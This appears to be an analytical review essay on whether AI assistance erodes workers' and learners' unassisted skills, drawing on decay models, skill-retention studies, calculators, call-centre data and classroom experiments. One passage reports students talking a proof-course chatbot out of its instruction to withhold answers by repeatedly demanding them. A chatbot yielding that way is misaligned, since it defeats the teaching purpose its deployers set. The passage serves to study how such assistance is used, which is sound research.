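The analyst's manager might instead decide how much she uses AI. He expects to stay for three years, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 33%, and he sets her use at 26%. Her output first rises by 19%. It falls below its original level after about four and a half years, by which time he has probably left, and ends up 7% below that level. Her skill settles at 74% of her potential instead of the 87.5% she would have chosen.

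She is now in the augmentation trap, because her lifetime payoff is 0.3% lower than if nobody had introduced AI. The model equates that payoff with her output, discounted at her own rate of 10%. A manager with a shorter horizon than hers always chooses more AI use than she would, but this does not always trap her. When β is 1, she is trapped only if he chooses more than twice as much as she would. A manager who expected to stay for four years would set AI use at 23%, which is more than she would like but leaves her slightly better off than with no AI.

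Workers may also value skill for reasons their employer ignores, such as being able to change jobs. This can create a trap even if both sides plan equally far ahead. A software engineer in a city with many employers has more to lose from fading skills than one in a town with a single employer.

The model's result is harsher when AI helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones. Beginners use it heavily and get little practice, so their skill declines and they use it even more. Experienced workers use it sparingly and continue to improve. In Caosun and Aral's example, where full potential is a skill level of 5, anyone who starts below about 1.67 eventually loses all skill, and anyone who starts above it reaches 5. A manager with a short horizon raises this threshold, so some people who would have become experts never do. Aouad and colleagues also derive a split between high and low skill,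 but from differences in how well people judge the AI's output.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, while its capacity for work that the AI does not cover falls by 41% to 79% over 2035 to 2050. These dates deserve little weight because they depend on an assumed adoption curve and an unmeasured rate at which AI absorbs experts' knowledge. The delay in lost output is more interesting because it resembles the way assisted output can hide a loss of skill.

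Caosun and Aral suggest testing their account with an experiment in which a firm randomly assigns some managers to short-term bonuses and others to performance measures covering several years. The managers on short-term bonuses should choose heavier AI use, and their workers should lose more skill, but only where the AI's benefits are close to the range that produces steady-state loss. If the incentives made no difference there, that would count against the explanation based on managers' time horizons.

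### How fast unpractised skills fade

All these models depend on a rate of skill decay. Researchers in psychology and medical education have measured how long people retain skills, mostly ones they had only recently learned. *The impact of simulation-based mastery learning, booster session timing and clinical exposure*, a survey of trainee doctors in Scotland, cites a meta-analysis that found substantial skill loss after 365 days without use.

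*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* estimates that after a year, novices had kept 76% of their improvement in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in rated quality. The median participant took six minutes longer than they had just after training. Most of the additional errors were dropped needles and threads, while unnecessary punctures of the practice tube did not increase, so even within one procedure, some skills fade more than others.

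If skill fades exponentially, these figures correspond to a κ of about 0.27 to 0.51 a year, which includes the 0.3 that Caosun and Aral assumed. A loss of 3% a day, as in *The Comfort Trap*, would leave practically no skill after a year. But the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the retained reduction in errors runs from 25% to 92%, which corresponds to a κ of 0.08 to 1.4.

Other skills decline at different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, found that emergency airway and defibrillation skills declined four to six months after training, laparoscopic surgery skills after six to eight months, and dialysis catheter insertion only after a year. It also found inconsistent evidence about how much skill people lose. In one study, orthopaedic trainees had completely lost the ability to perform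 a simulated shoulder procedure after six months without using it, while another review found no complete losses between four months and two years. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports similar conflicts, with some studies finding skills intact after 14 months, and attributes them to small samples and differing study designs.

These studies don't give a decay rate for the analyst. Most of them concern physical procedures and recent learners, whereas she has written reports for years. She also still reads and checks what her assistant writes, which is surely better practice than doing nothing. A rate measured in people who stopped altogether may therefore overstate her loss, although it could be about right for parts of the job she no longer does, such as working out a report's argument before writing it.

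### Where the conclusion fails

The case for skill loss is weakest for skills that hardly fade. In the forum post's formula, S approaches 1 as d approaches zero, provided there is some practice. Aouad and colleagues accept that their paradox is unlikely for foundational skills that decay little, and expect it more for new and advanced ones, such as using a programming library someone has just learned. Some skills do seem to last, at least for a while. *Medical student medium-term skill retention following cardiac point-of-care ultrasound training* discusses a study by Rappaport and colleagues in which students became worse at obtaining certain heart images within four to eight weeks, but their lung and vascular imaging showed no statistically significant decline.

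Slow decay is less reassuring in Caosun and Aral's model because κ sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. A low κ delays the loss without reducing it, though at a κ of 0.03 half the fall would take 23 years, which is most of a career. Slow decay also doesn't protect a beginner from missed learning. With d at zero, everyone eventually reaches the peak under the formula, but someone who practises a tenth as much takes about ten times as long.

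The conclusion also fails if people practise elsewhere. Suppose the analyst who uses AI for half her work does an equal amount of similar writing without AI in another role. Only a quarter of her total practice is then assisted, and in Caosun and Aral's model she settles at three quarters of her potential instead of half. Regular training could also provide the extra practice. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that several studies reported rapid decay after a single training session, while repeated or spaced sessions sustained skill better. The follow-up periods were often short and several of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, but the pattern fits the models. Researchers therefore can't predict a loss of skill from a fall in unassisted practice at work unless they also know how much the person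 practises elsewhere.

Help that teaches is a more basic exception. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that they rule it out by assuming that AI use always reduces the accumulation of skill. A small change to their equation shows how much depends on this. Suppose an hour of assisted work provides a fraction θ of the practice in an unassisted hour. Skill then settles at

S = P[1 − (1 − θ)u]

For an analyst who uses AI for half her work, this gives 50% of her potential when θ is 0, 80% when θ is 0.6, and 100% when θ is 1. Answer-giving help presumably has a low θ and guided help a higher one. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, which suggests that θ can exceed 1, at least for students over a short period.

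Each model also tracks only one skill. Caosun and Aral note that a programmer who delegates routine coding may lose fluency in a language while getting better at designing systems or judging AI output. If those new abilities last and are useful enough, she could be better off overall even where their model predicts a loss.

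## The case that losing some unassisted skill is a fair exchange

Over the year the analyst's unassisted marks fell from 70 to 60, but the reports she wrote with her assistant improved from 75 to 85. Someone who thinks this is a fair exchange can accept that her loss is real and that her manager can't see it in the finished work. They would say the assistance is worth more than the skill she lost.

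Their argument starts with the people the work is for. A patient wants a correct diagnosis and a customer wants working software, and neither is better off because the doctor or the support worker could have managed alone. The tool is also there most of the time. Suppose the analyst would have stayed at 70 if she had never used the assistant, and that it is unavailable for a share q of her reports. Her average mark is then

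85(1 − q) + 60q = 85 − 25q

which stays above 70 until q reaches 60%. Even an assistant that failed every other month would leave the board with better reports on average.

The analyst can also spend the time she saves on harder work, such as finding out why gas prices moved, and she may become good at it. A test of her drafting would not measure that improvement.

People have let many skills lapse without much regret. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and hardly anyone extracts square roots by hand. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recall that Plato condemned writing for much the same reason people now worry about AI, yet few people think literacy has diminished human thought. They also cite a meta-analysis that pooled 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk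 of cognitive impairment. This is weak support for the exchange, because people whose minds are already declining may stop using technology, and general cognitive impairment is different from losing a specific skill such as report writing.

The historical examples are also subject to selection bias, because people often deliberately keep up the skills they would miss. Hospitals, for example, retrain their staff in resuscitation because they would regret losing that skill.

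### What calculators did to arithmetic

Classroom calculators are a better precedent, because researchers measured the effects on pupils. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 early experiments, which typically let some classes use calculators during maths lessons and not others. Two larger meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 (79 studies) and Ellington in 2003 (54 studies), both found that calculators generally improved or preserved pupils' skills.

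Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, the dissertation that preceded her article, gives separate results for tests with and without a calculator. When pupils had calculators in the test, those who had used them in lessons did better at every grade and ability level. That result concerns assisted performance and doesn't show what the pupils could do alone. The tests without calculators do:

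| Pupils who had used calculators in lessons | Computation and similar skills, tested without a calculator |
|---|---|
| Low ability, all grades | improved |
| Average ability, high school | improved |
| Average ability, up to eighth grade | no clear change |
| High ability, all grades | no clear change |

Problem solving without a calculator improved in all grades. One would expect this if pupils put the effort they saved on sums into harder questions, though it doesn't prove that they did.

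Ellington had too little data to conclude firmly whether pupils retained their skills, or to analyse at all whether they could apply them in new settings. Her results also come from classes that added calculators to traditional instruction, so most of the pupils were still learning to do arithmetic by hand. As late as 1982, fewer than a fifth of American elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in maths lessons, so many children first used them after they had learned to add and multiply.

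Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in fourth grade, when children are nine or ten. Sustained calculator use seemed to harm the basic skills of average pupils in that grade. Children of that age are often still learning long multiplication and division, so the harm may have come from using a calculator before learning the skill. The result may also be chance, since Ellington found no harm to average pupils in the combined results for grades up to eighth.

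The comparison with AI is even looser. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but someone using an AI assistant to produce a report can leave both the argument and the writing to it. Margondai and colleagues suggest that this could make AI different from earlier tools, but they call it a hypothesis with limited support so far.

### Support workers during an outage

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested replies during their chats. Its developer had trained it further on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Workers gained access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could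 compare changes among those who had the assistant with changes among those who did not.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, and workers with two months' experience and the AI did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. This is a strong case for judging people by their assisted performance, but the most skilled workers resolved no more problems an hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. They still followed more of the AI's suggestions over time. For these workers, the exchange looks doubtful even while they have the AI.

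Technical failures sometimes took the assistant away for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. In one case, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. These outages accidentally tested how workers performed without help. Their chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before they ever had the assistant, whereas they should have been longer if the workers had simply come to depend on it. Workers who had used the assistant for a month were not much faster than at the start, but those who had used it for three months were. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month, but not among those who had often ignored them.

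This looks like learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers who tried the AI's advice could see how customers reacted, and that managers had previously offered them little more than brief weekly coaching. But outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems. Also, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before while the AI was working, so workers were apparently quicker without it than with it. The time spent reading suggestions could explain this, but the outage figure could also be too high.

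The outage analysis measures only speed, because the researchers had no data on whether each chat solved the customer's problem. Faster chats do not necessarily solve more problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days.

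The setting was also favourable because the workers had plenty of practice on their own, unlike an analyst who pastes in whole paragraphs. On average they adopted only 38% of the suggestions, and in normal operation the system offered none in 30% to 40% of chats. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, adds that the study covers one kind of work at one firm and is less conclusive than a long randomised trial of retained skill would be.

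Defenders of the exchange cite the evidence on calculators and the call centre. Like a null result in Norwegian colonoscopy, that evidence suggests that people can use a tool and keep their skill. If so, there is no exchange to defend, because users give up nothing. The evidence can't show that a loss of skill, where one occurs, is worth accepting.

### If the tool is part of the thinker

A philosophical version of the argument holds that an unassisted test measures the wrong thing. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which a player must see whether a falling shape fits a gap. Rotating the shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players rotate shapes on the screen partly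 to find out whether they fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, most people would count it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. They think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

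They did not discuss tests of skill, but their argument can easily be extended to them. They accept that people become less competent when someone takes the external part away, and compare this to removing part of the brain. If Otto couldn't say where the museum was after someone took his notebook, that wouldn't show that he hadn't known before. On this view, the analyst's 60 in December is also a poor measure of her ability, because her manager took away part of her mind before marking the report.

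Clark and Chalmers think a resource can count among a person's real abilities if it is reliably there when she needs it, even if she can't take it everywhere. An occasional interruption doesn't rule it out, since brains also fail from time to time, during sleep or after too much to drink. Clark and Chalmers still grant that the abilities she can take anywhere are of interest in their own right.

A harder objection concerns trust. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of what Otto believes partly because he automatically accepts what it contains. Margondai and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an AI's output this way, so a well-used assistant is "consulted, not extended". This leaves the defender with a problem whether or not the analyst checks each draft. If she does, her assistant isn't much like Otto's notebook, and she needs enough skill to do the checking. If she accepts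 each draft unread, the comparison holds, but nobody is supervising the assistant.

An assistant may still be part of how the analyst thinks even if she doubts much of what it writes. The philosopher Gertler separates two parts of Clark and Chalmers's original argument. One is about processes, such as the work of a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her at all times, and the other, which is more contentious, is about beliefs like Otto's. Clark and Chalmers introduce automatic acceptance when discussing beliefs, whereas drafting a report is a process.

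But even if the assistant is part of her, it doesn't follow that her manager should never test her without it. A doctor who suspects that one of a patient's legs has weakened will test it separately, even though the patient walks on both. The analyst's assistant also belongs to a company, which can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Clark and Chalmers themselves suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious, morally, as interfering with the person. The extended mind is a good argument for measuring assisted performance and for taking the withdrawal of a tool seriously, but a much weaker one against unassisted tests, which show how much the analyst would lose if the assistant were withdrawn.

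### When the assistant fails or is wrong

An average mark of 85 − 25q weights every report equally, but an outage might come in the month when the board decides whether to build a power station. If the reports she writes without the assistant matter ten times as much as the others, her losses of 10 points on each of them outweigh her gains of 15 points on each assisted report once q exceeds 13%. If they matter a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 1.5%.

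AI help could plausibly fail at bad moments, as Bainbridge observed of automated plants. The call-centre assistant gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, so it could leave workers to handle unusual problems alone.

An assistant can also be available but give wrong answers. Tsipursky describes a study in which 758 knowledge workers attempted realistic consulting tasks. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, people who had it did more work, faster and better. On a problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the AI, people who had it were 19% less likely to find the right answer than people working without it. Nothing in the study suggests that the participants who failed to overrule the AI's bad advice had lost any knowledge or skill. People with weaker skills would probably do worse, though the experiment didn't test this.

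Aviation research gives some reason to think that the skills people need for checking are more vulnerable than manual ones. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Casner and others which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but that their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next declined. If AI assistance works similarly, the analyst may go on writing good sentences while becoming worse at noticing that a draft's argument is wrong. Supervision is also demanding. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) draws on more than 30 years of automation research, and explains that people who supervise a system without enough support can be overburdened by trying to decipher its output and spot errors.

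Learners raise a different problem because they would be giving up a skill they have never had and are poorly placed to judge its worth. The evidence on beginners is mixed. The newest support workers gained the most from their assistant and seem to have learned from it, but Tsipursky also reports a school experiment in which pupils who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than pupils who had no AI.

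### Four conditions for a fair exchange

Most people don't mind forgetting telephone numbers, but they would want a surgeon to be able to finish an operation after a software crash. In the cases between these, the two sides disagree about four conditions.

They disagree first about whether the tool will stay available. A basic calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974, but within a few years almost every American home had one, and no manufacturer could take it back. The analyst's assistant is a service that her employer rents. She could lose it if she changes jobs, or if the supplier goes out of business or replaces the model with one that suits her less. A defender can reply that several companies sell similar assistants and are unlikely to disappear together. The analyst's average of 85 − 25q shows that frequent failures can be tolerable when the stakes are always the same, so assessing this condition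 requires knowing what is at stake during a failure as well as how often failures happen.

The exchange also depends on whether supervising the tool requires the skill that the person is losing. Often it doesn't. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, and a shopkeeper with a calculator seldom needs to check it at all. But the analyst needs much of the same knowledge to check a paragraph about gas prices as she would to write it. If AI assistants became reliable enough to need no supervision, the exchange would look better for experts and learners alike, provided the first condition also held.

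Many would also want the user to have chosen the exchange knowingly. In Caosun and Aral's model, the exchange can be rational for a worker who decides for herself but bad for one whose manager decides for her. At the call centre, workers could ignore the AI, but managers decided who received it, and bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up an estimated 20% to 40% of typical pay. Under that pressure, the choice is only partly the worker's own, and she can hardly make it knowingly if she can't tell that her skill is declining. Patients and customers bear some of the risk too, and they usually have no say.

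Finally, a loss matters less if the person can reverse it. Caosun and Aral assume that people relearn at the same rate as they forget. At the rate in their example, an analyst who stopped using AI would need about 2.3 years to regain half of what she had lost. People often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so this estimate may be too pessimistic. A trainee who never learned the skill would have to start from the beginning. An analyst can relearn from colleagues who still write their own reports, but not if all of them have made the same exchange. The AI might not make up for the lost skill either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions may be worse at solving new problems if the best workers contribute fewer original solutions.

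## The case that the way help is given decides the outcome

The analyst may not have to choose between better reports and her own skill. A third view is that the outcome depends on the kind of help she gets. If the AI gives her answers, she loses practice at writing, but if it guides her, she may lose nothing and could even become a better writer. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), an evidence review from a company that sells AI assistants, takes roughly this position. It warns that people's reasoning and analysis can suffer when they use AI to skip the struggle that would have taught them a skill.

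Researchers who built teaching software faced this problem before chatbots existed. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* that Koedinger and Aleven called it the assistance dilemma in 2007. A student who gets too little help may stay stuck, and one who gets too much may never do the thinking that produces learning.

If the third view is right, people who receive answers should later do worse alone than people who never had the AI, while people who receive guidance should do at least as well. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to receive answers, guidance or no AI. Most experiments instead randomise access to an AI and let people use it as they like, so the result depends partly on how many of them ask for answers.

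### A chatbot and a tutor in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of high school students, nearly a thousand in all, who practised maths problems. One group used GPT Base, which behaved much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions meant to protect learning. It gave teacher-designed hints and held back direct solutions, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the group that had none.

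| | Grades in practice, with the AI | Grades in the later exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

The result for GPT Base is what the third view predicts for help that gives answers. The practice grades of GPT Tutor's users more than doubled, but these students did not do significantly better in the exam than students who had practised alone. Bastani and colleagues claim only that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely mitigated the harm.

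The trial also can't show why GPT Tutor was safer, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and used hints that teachers had prepared. Its students got higher practice grades than students who were free to ask for answers. Withholding answers could hardly have caused that, so the hints probably helped. A company that only told its chatbot to stop giving answers might not get the same result.

Good hints can teach, at least over one session. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints while they worked on algebra or statistics. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, though the gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. This is evidence that guidance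 can be better than no help, but it doesn't show how guidance compares with a chatbot that answers anything.

### Fifteen minutes with answers on demand

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested how people perform just after losing access to a chatbot. In the first of the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems online for a flat fee. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed GPT-5 without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

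This experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the AI could solve three problems without knowing any fractions. After this check and a test of attention, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group and 120 of 163 in the group without it. If everyone dropped would have failed all three final problems, including them would make the success rates about 55% with the AI and 54% without it, and the gap would almost disappear. That is an extreme assumption, but some of the gap surely comes from the exclusions.

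Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed a second experiment to fix it. They gave 667 new participants a short test before anyone had the AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They dropped similar shares of both groups, 12% and 13%. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost an aid before the final problems. The AI group solved 71% of those problems and the others 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the 0.45 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The AI group got 76% right and the others 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Given the result of the second experiment, Fan's figure of 0.42 for the whole set looks too high for arithmetic.

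Part of the drop came from people giving up. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the others about 83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slow and effortful by comparison, and that people who haven't worked alone never find out what they can do. Both explanations concern motivation more than knowledge of fractions. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems, unlike an analyst whose manager is waiting for a report.

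### People who chose their own kind of help

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| No access (comparison group) | – | 77% |

The table is weaker evidence for the third view than it first appears. People who asked for answers did badly, and those who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, but these groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than people who never had it. Neither group got any help from the AI, so it can't easily explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or keener to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less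 keen. The groups did not differ significantly on the earlier test, but it had only three easy questions and could have missed real differences. Liu and colleagues also say that this comparison isn't necessarily causal.

The same difficulty affects Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who learned a new library with AI did worse on a later quiz. Fan gives the difference as 0.74 standard deviations, which is large, and reports that the AI saved no significant amount of time. Using the AI therefore looks like a poor choice for these programmers, even to someone who cares only about assisted performance. Shen and Tamkin also studied recordings of the programmers' screens and found that those who asked the AI to explain the code it had written did better on the quiz than those who delegated the work or kept asking it to fix errors. The experiment assigned access to the AI at random,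 so the lower average score is good evidence of an effect, although Liu and colleagues count the experiment among those with small samples. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the difference between those groups is weaker evidence.

A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found a similar gap. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But people who find puzzles hard presumably ask for more help, so the gap doesn't show that the help slowed them down.

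### Experiments in which AI users learned as much or more

Contractor and Reyes found in a trial that access to an ordinary chatbot improved learning. Students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and about two thirds of those students used it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students with access averaged 7.2 percentage points more than the others, who got 56.3% right. A week later both groups had forgotten some of the material, and students with access led by 3.9 points, with the others averaging 50.0%. The 95% confidence interval for that later lead runs from just below zero to about 8 points, so the lead probably lasted but may not have.

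These results also allow a rough estimate of θ, the practice value of an assisted hour relative to an unassisted one. Students without AI improved by about 26 points during the session, and students with access to it improved by about 33, so θ is about 1.3 for this task.

The first test probably overstates the benefit, because students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules while taking it. When Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. They found no violations in the second session a week later, so the gain of 0.21 standard deviations measured then is cleaner evidence, though the estimate is not very precise.

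The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the users, 61% mainly worked alongside it, for example by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, by 1.5 standard deviations, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. The third view predicts this pattern, but 9% is only about six students. And the students who did both scored at least as well on each test as those who mainly worked alongside the AI, so having it draft part of an essay did no obvious harm to people who also asked it to explain the subject.

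Their results are not unusual. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average is evidence against the claim that AI help generally harms learning in the short run. However, guided help may explain part of the gain, because many experiments in this field test tools with built-in hints, limits or other teaching features.

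Other experiments have found little effect on learning in either direction. Chen and colleagues describe one in which Bassner and others gave people a 90-minute programming exercise with an AI tutor that offered hints, unrestricted ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither gained significantly more knowledge. The hint-based tutor also did no better than ChatGPT, which counts against the view that the way help is given decides the outcome.

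Chen and colleagues ran their own trial in a university course on mathematical proof. They randomly assigned 153 students to get an AI system either after the first midterm exam or after the second. Between the midterms, students with the system scored 2.56 points higher on homework than those without it. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower, after adjustment for earlier exam results. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher, includes losses of several points and only very small benefits.

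### Steering people away from answers

Developers can't assume that users will receive guided help just because a chatbot is set up to give it. The chatbot in the proof course was instructed to ask questions instead of giving final answers or complete proof steps, but students could get round this by insisting. One replied to its questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and received more of the solution each time. Of the 106 students who used the chatbot in the later part of the course, 51 opened at least one session by asking for an answer.

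Guidance can also be wrong, and a tutor's question helps only if it directs the learner to the right problem. One student was trying to count the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks. The student chose two jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, and then a suit for each. This method gives 84,480 hands instead of the correct 103,776 because it leaves out hands in which two of the other cards share a rank. The chatbot suggested the opposite mistake, that the method counted some hands more than once.

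Chen and colleagues also built a second tool that required students to write a proof, then gave feedback on it. Once all students had access to both tools, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Use of the feedback tool showed no such pattern. The researchers therefore advise against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. They may be right, but less confident students used both tools more, and the study did not randomly assign students to one tool or the other. The researchers propose a trial that would compare answers, hints and feedback on attempts, all using the same underlying model.

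Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that come closer to this. In each, researchers randomly chose some people to steer towards more active use of the same AI tool. The table shows how much this changed later test scores compared with ordinary use.

| What researchers added | Change in later scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A tutoring prompt that withheld answers (Bastani and colleagues) | +0.18 |
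| Written guidance on how to use the AI | +0.22 |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor with built-in support (Bassner and others) | no clear difference |
| Written guidance, in another course | no gain in exam scores |

This is the best evidence for the third view, because steering was assigned at random and four of the six results are positive. The gains are mostly modest, and they are measured against ordinary AI use, which is easier to improve on than no AI. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a gain of 0.18 only brought students back to about where they would have been without either tool. Measuring behaviour alone can also mislead. In the final row, the guidance reduced how often students pasted in whole questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

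Most of this research concerns students. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested a similar approach on work much like the analyst's. They asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs with an AI, one on a four-day week and one on hybrid working. For the first brief, about half the workers also had panels that appeared before the AI produced a draft. The panels showed questions about who would read the brief and what it should achieve, then suggested ways to break the task into parts.

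Workers with the panels wrote slightly better briefs, scoring 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels, but those who had used them before still scored 0.07 points higher and gave the AI clearer instructions. An AI grader assigned these scores, and human raters who marked a sample of the briefs found a larger advantage. Three days later, 65% of the workers who had used the panels could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

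With the panels, workers spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16, found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. A developer who relied on users' ratings might therefore remove the panels. Because everyone had the AI for both briefs, the experiment measured how well people direct an assistant, not whether the panels helped anyone write a brief alone.

### Why the results point in different directions

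Tsipursky suggests that the outcome depends on what people have to do with the help. A support worker who edits a suggested reply still gets some practice and feedback, but a student who copies a solution gets neither. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no study has tested it against other explanations. The experiments also differ in several other ways that could reverse the result.

One factor is what people do with the time they save. Contractor and Reyes kept everyone in the room for about the same time, so students who wrote less had little to do but read. Among students with AI access, the share of time spent writing fell by about 5 percentage points, while the share spent reading and searching rose by about 4. Outside a laboratory, they might have left early. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes describe, the AI users who finished their homework fastest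 accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students.

The comparison group also matters. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, anyone who got a problem wrong immediately saw the correct solution, with or without the AI. The comparison group was therefore getting practice with feedback, which is hard to improve on. Contractor and Reyes's comparison group had a short introductory text, Google, Wikipedia and a library website, and had to work out difficult points for themselves, so an AI that explains things has more to offer there.

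The tests also required different things. Fraction problems and proofs require the same steps that the AI had been doing. A test on carbon capture mostly requires facts and concepts, which a student can learn from a good explanation. Harm would then be most likely when people have the AI do a step that they later have to do alone. This fits most of the results, but I would not be surprised by exceptions, because the studies also differ in age group, model and length.

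Incentives could explain some of the rest. Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes's students earned a lottery ticket for each correct test answer. Contractor and Reyes include this kind of motive in a simple model where reading and writing both teach the student and improve the essay. If AI writes the essay, the student's own reading and writing no longer improve it, so the student puts less effort into both. If AI only explains the material, the student learns more from each minute of reading. The same chatbot can therefore help a student who wants to understand the subject and harm one who only wants the grade.

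Experience may matter, but the evidence conflicts. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers by Autor and others, in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unassisted work but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell what made a draft good. If so, an experienced analyst might learn from her assistant's paragraphs while the trainee only copies them. At the call centre, however, the newest workers gained the most.

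A finished answer does not always teach less than a hint. In an experiment that Kewenig and colleagues cite, people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They made less effort during practice than others did, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. A finished letter can serve as a model for writing another. The third view is therefore more plausible as a claim about what the learner does than as a rule that answers harm learning and hints help it.

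### After the experiment ends

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. Neither experiment measured what happens when someone uses an assistant every day for a year. The models of decay and practice show how small losses could add up, but applying them requires knowing how much of each loss persists, which can't be measured in a single session.

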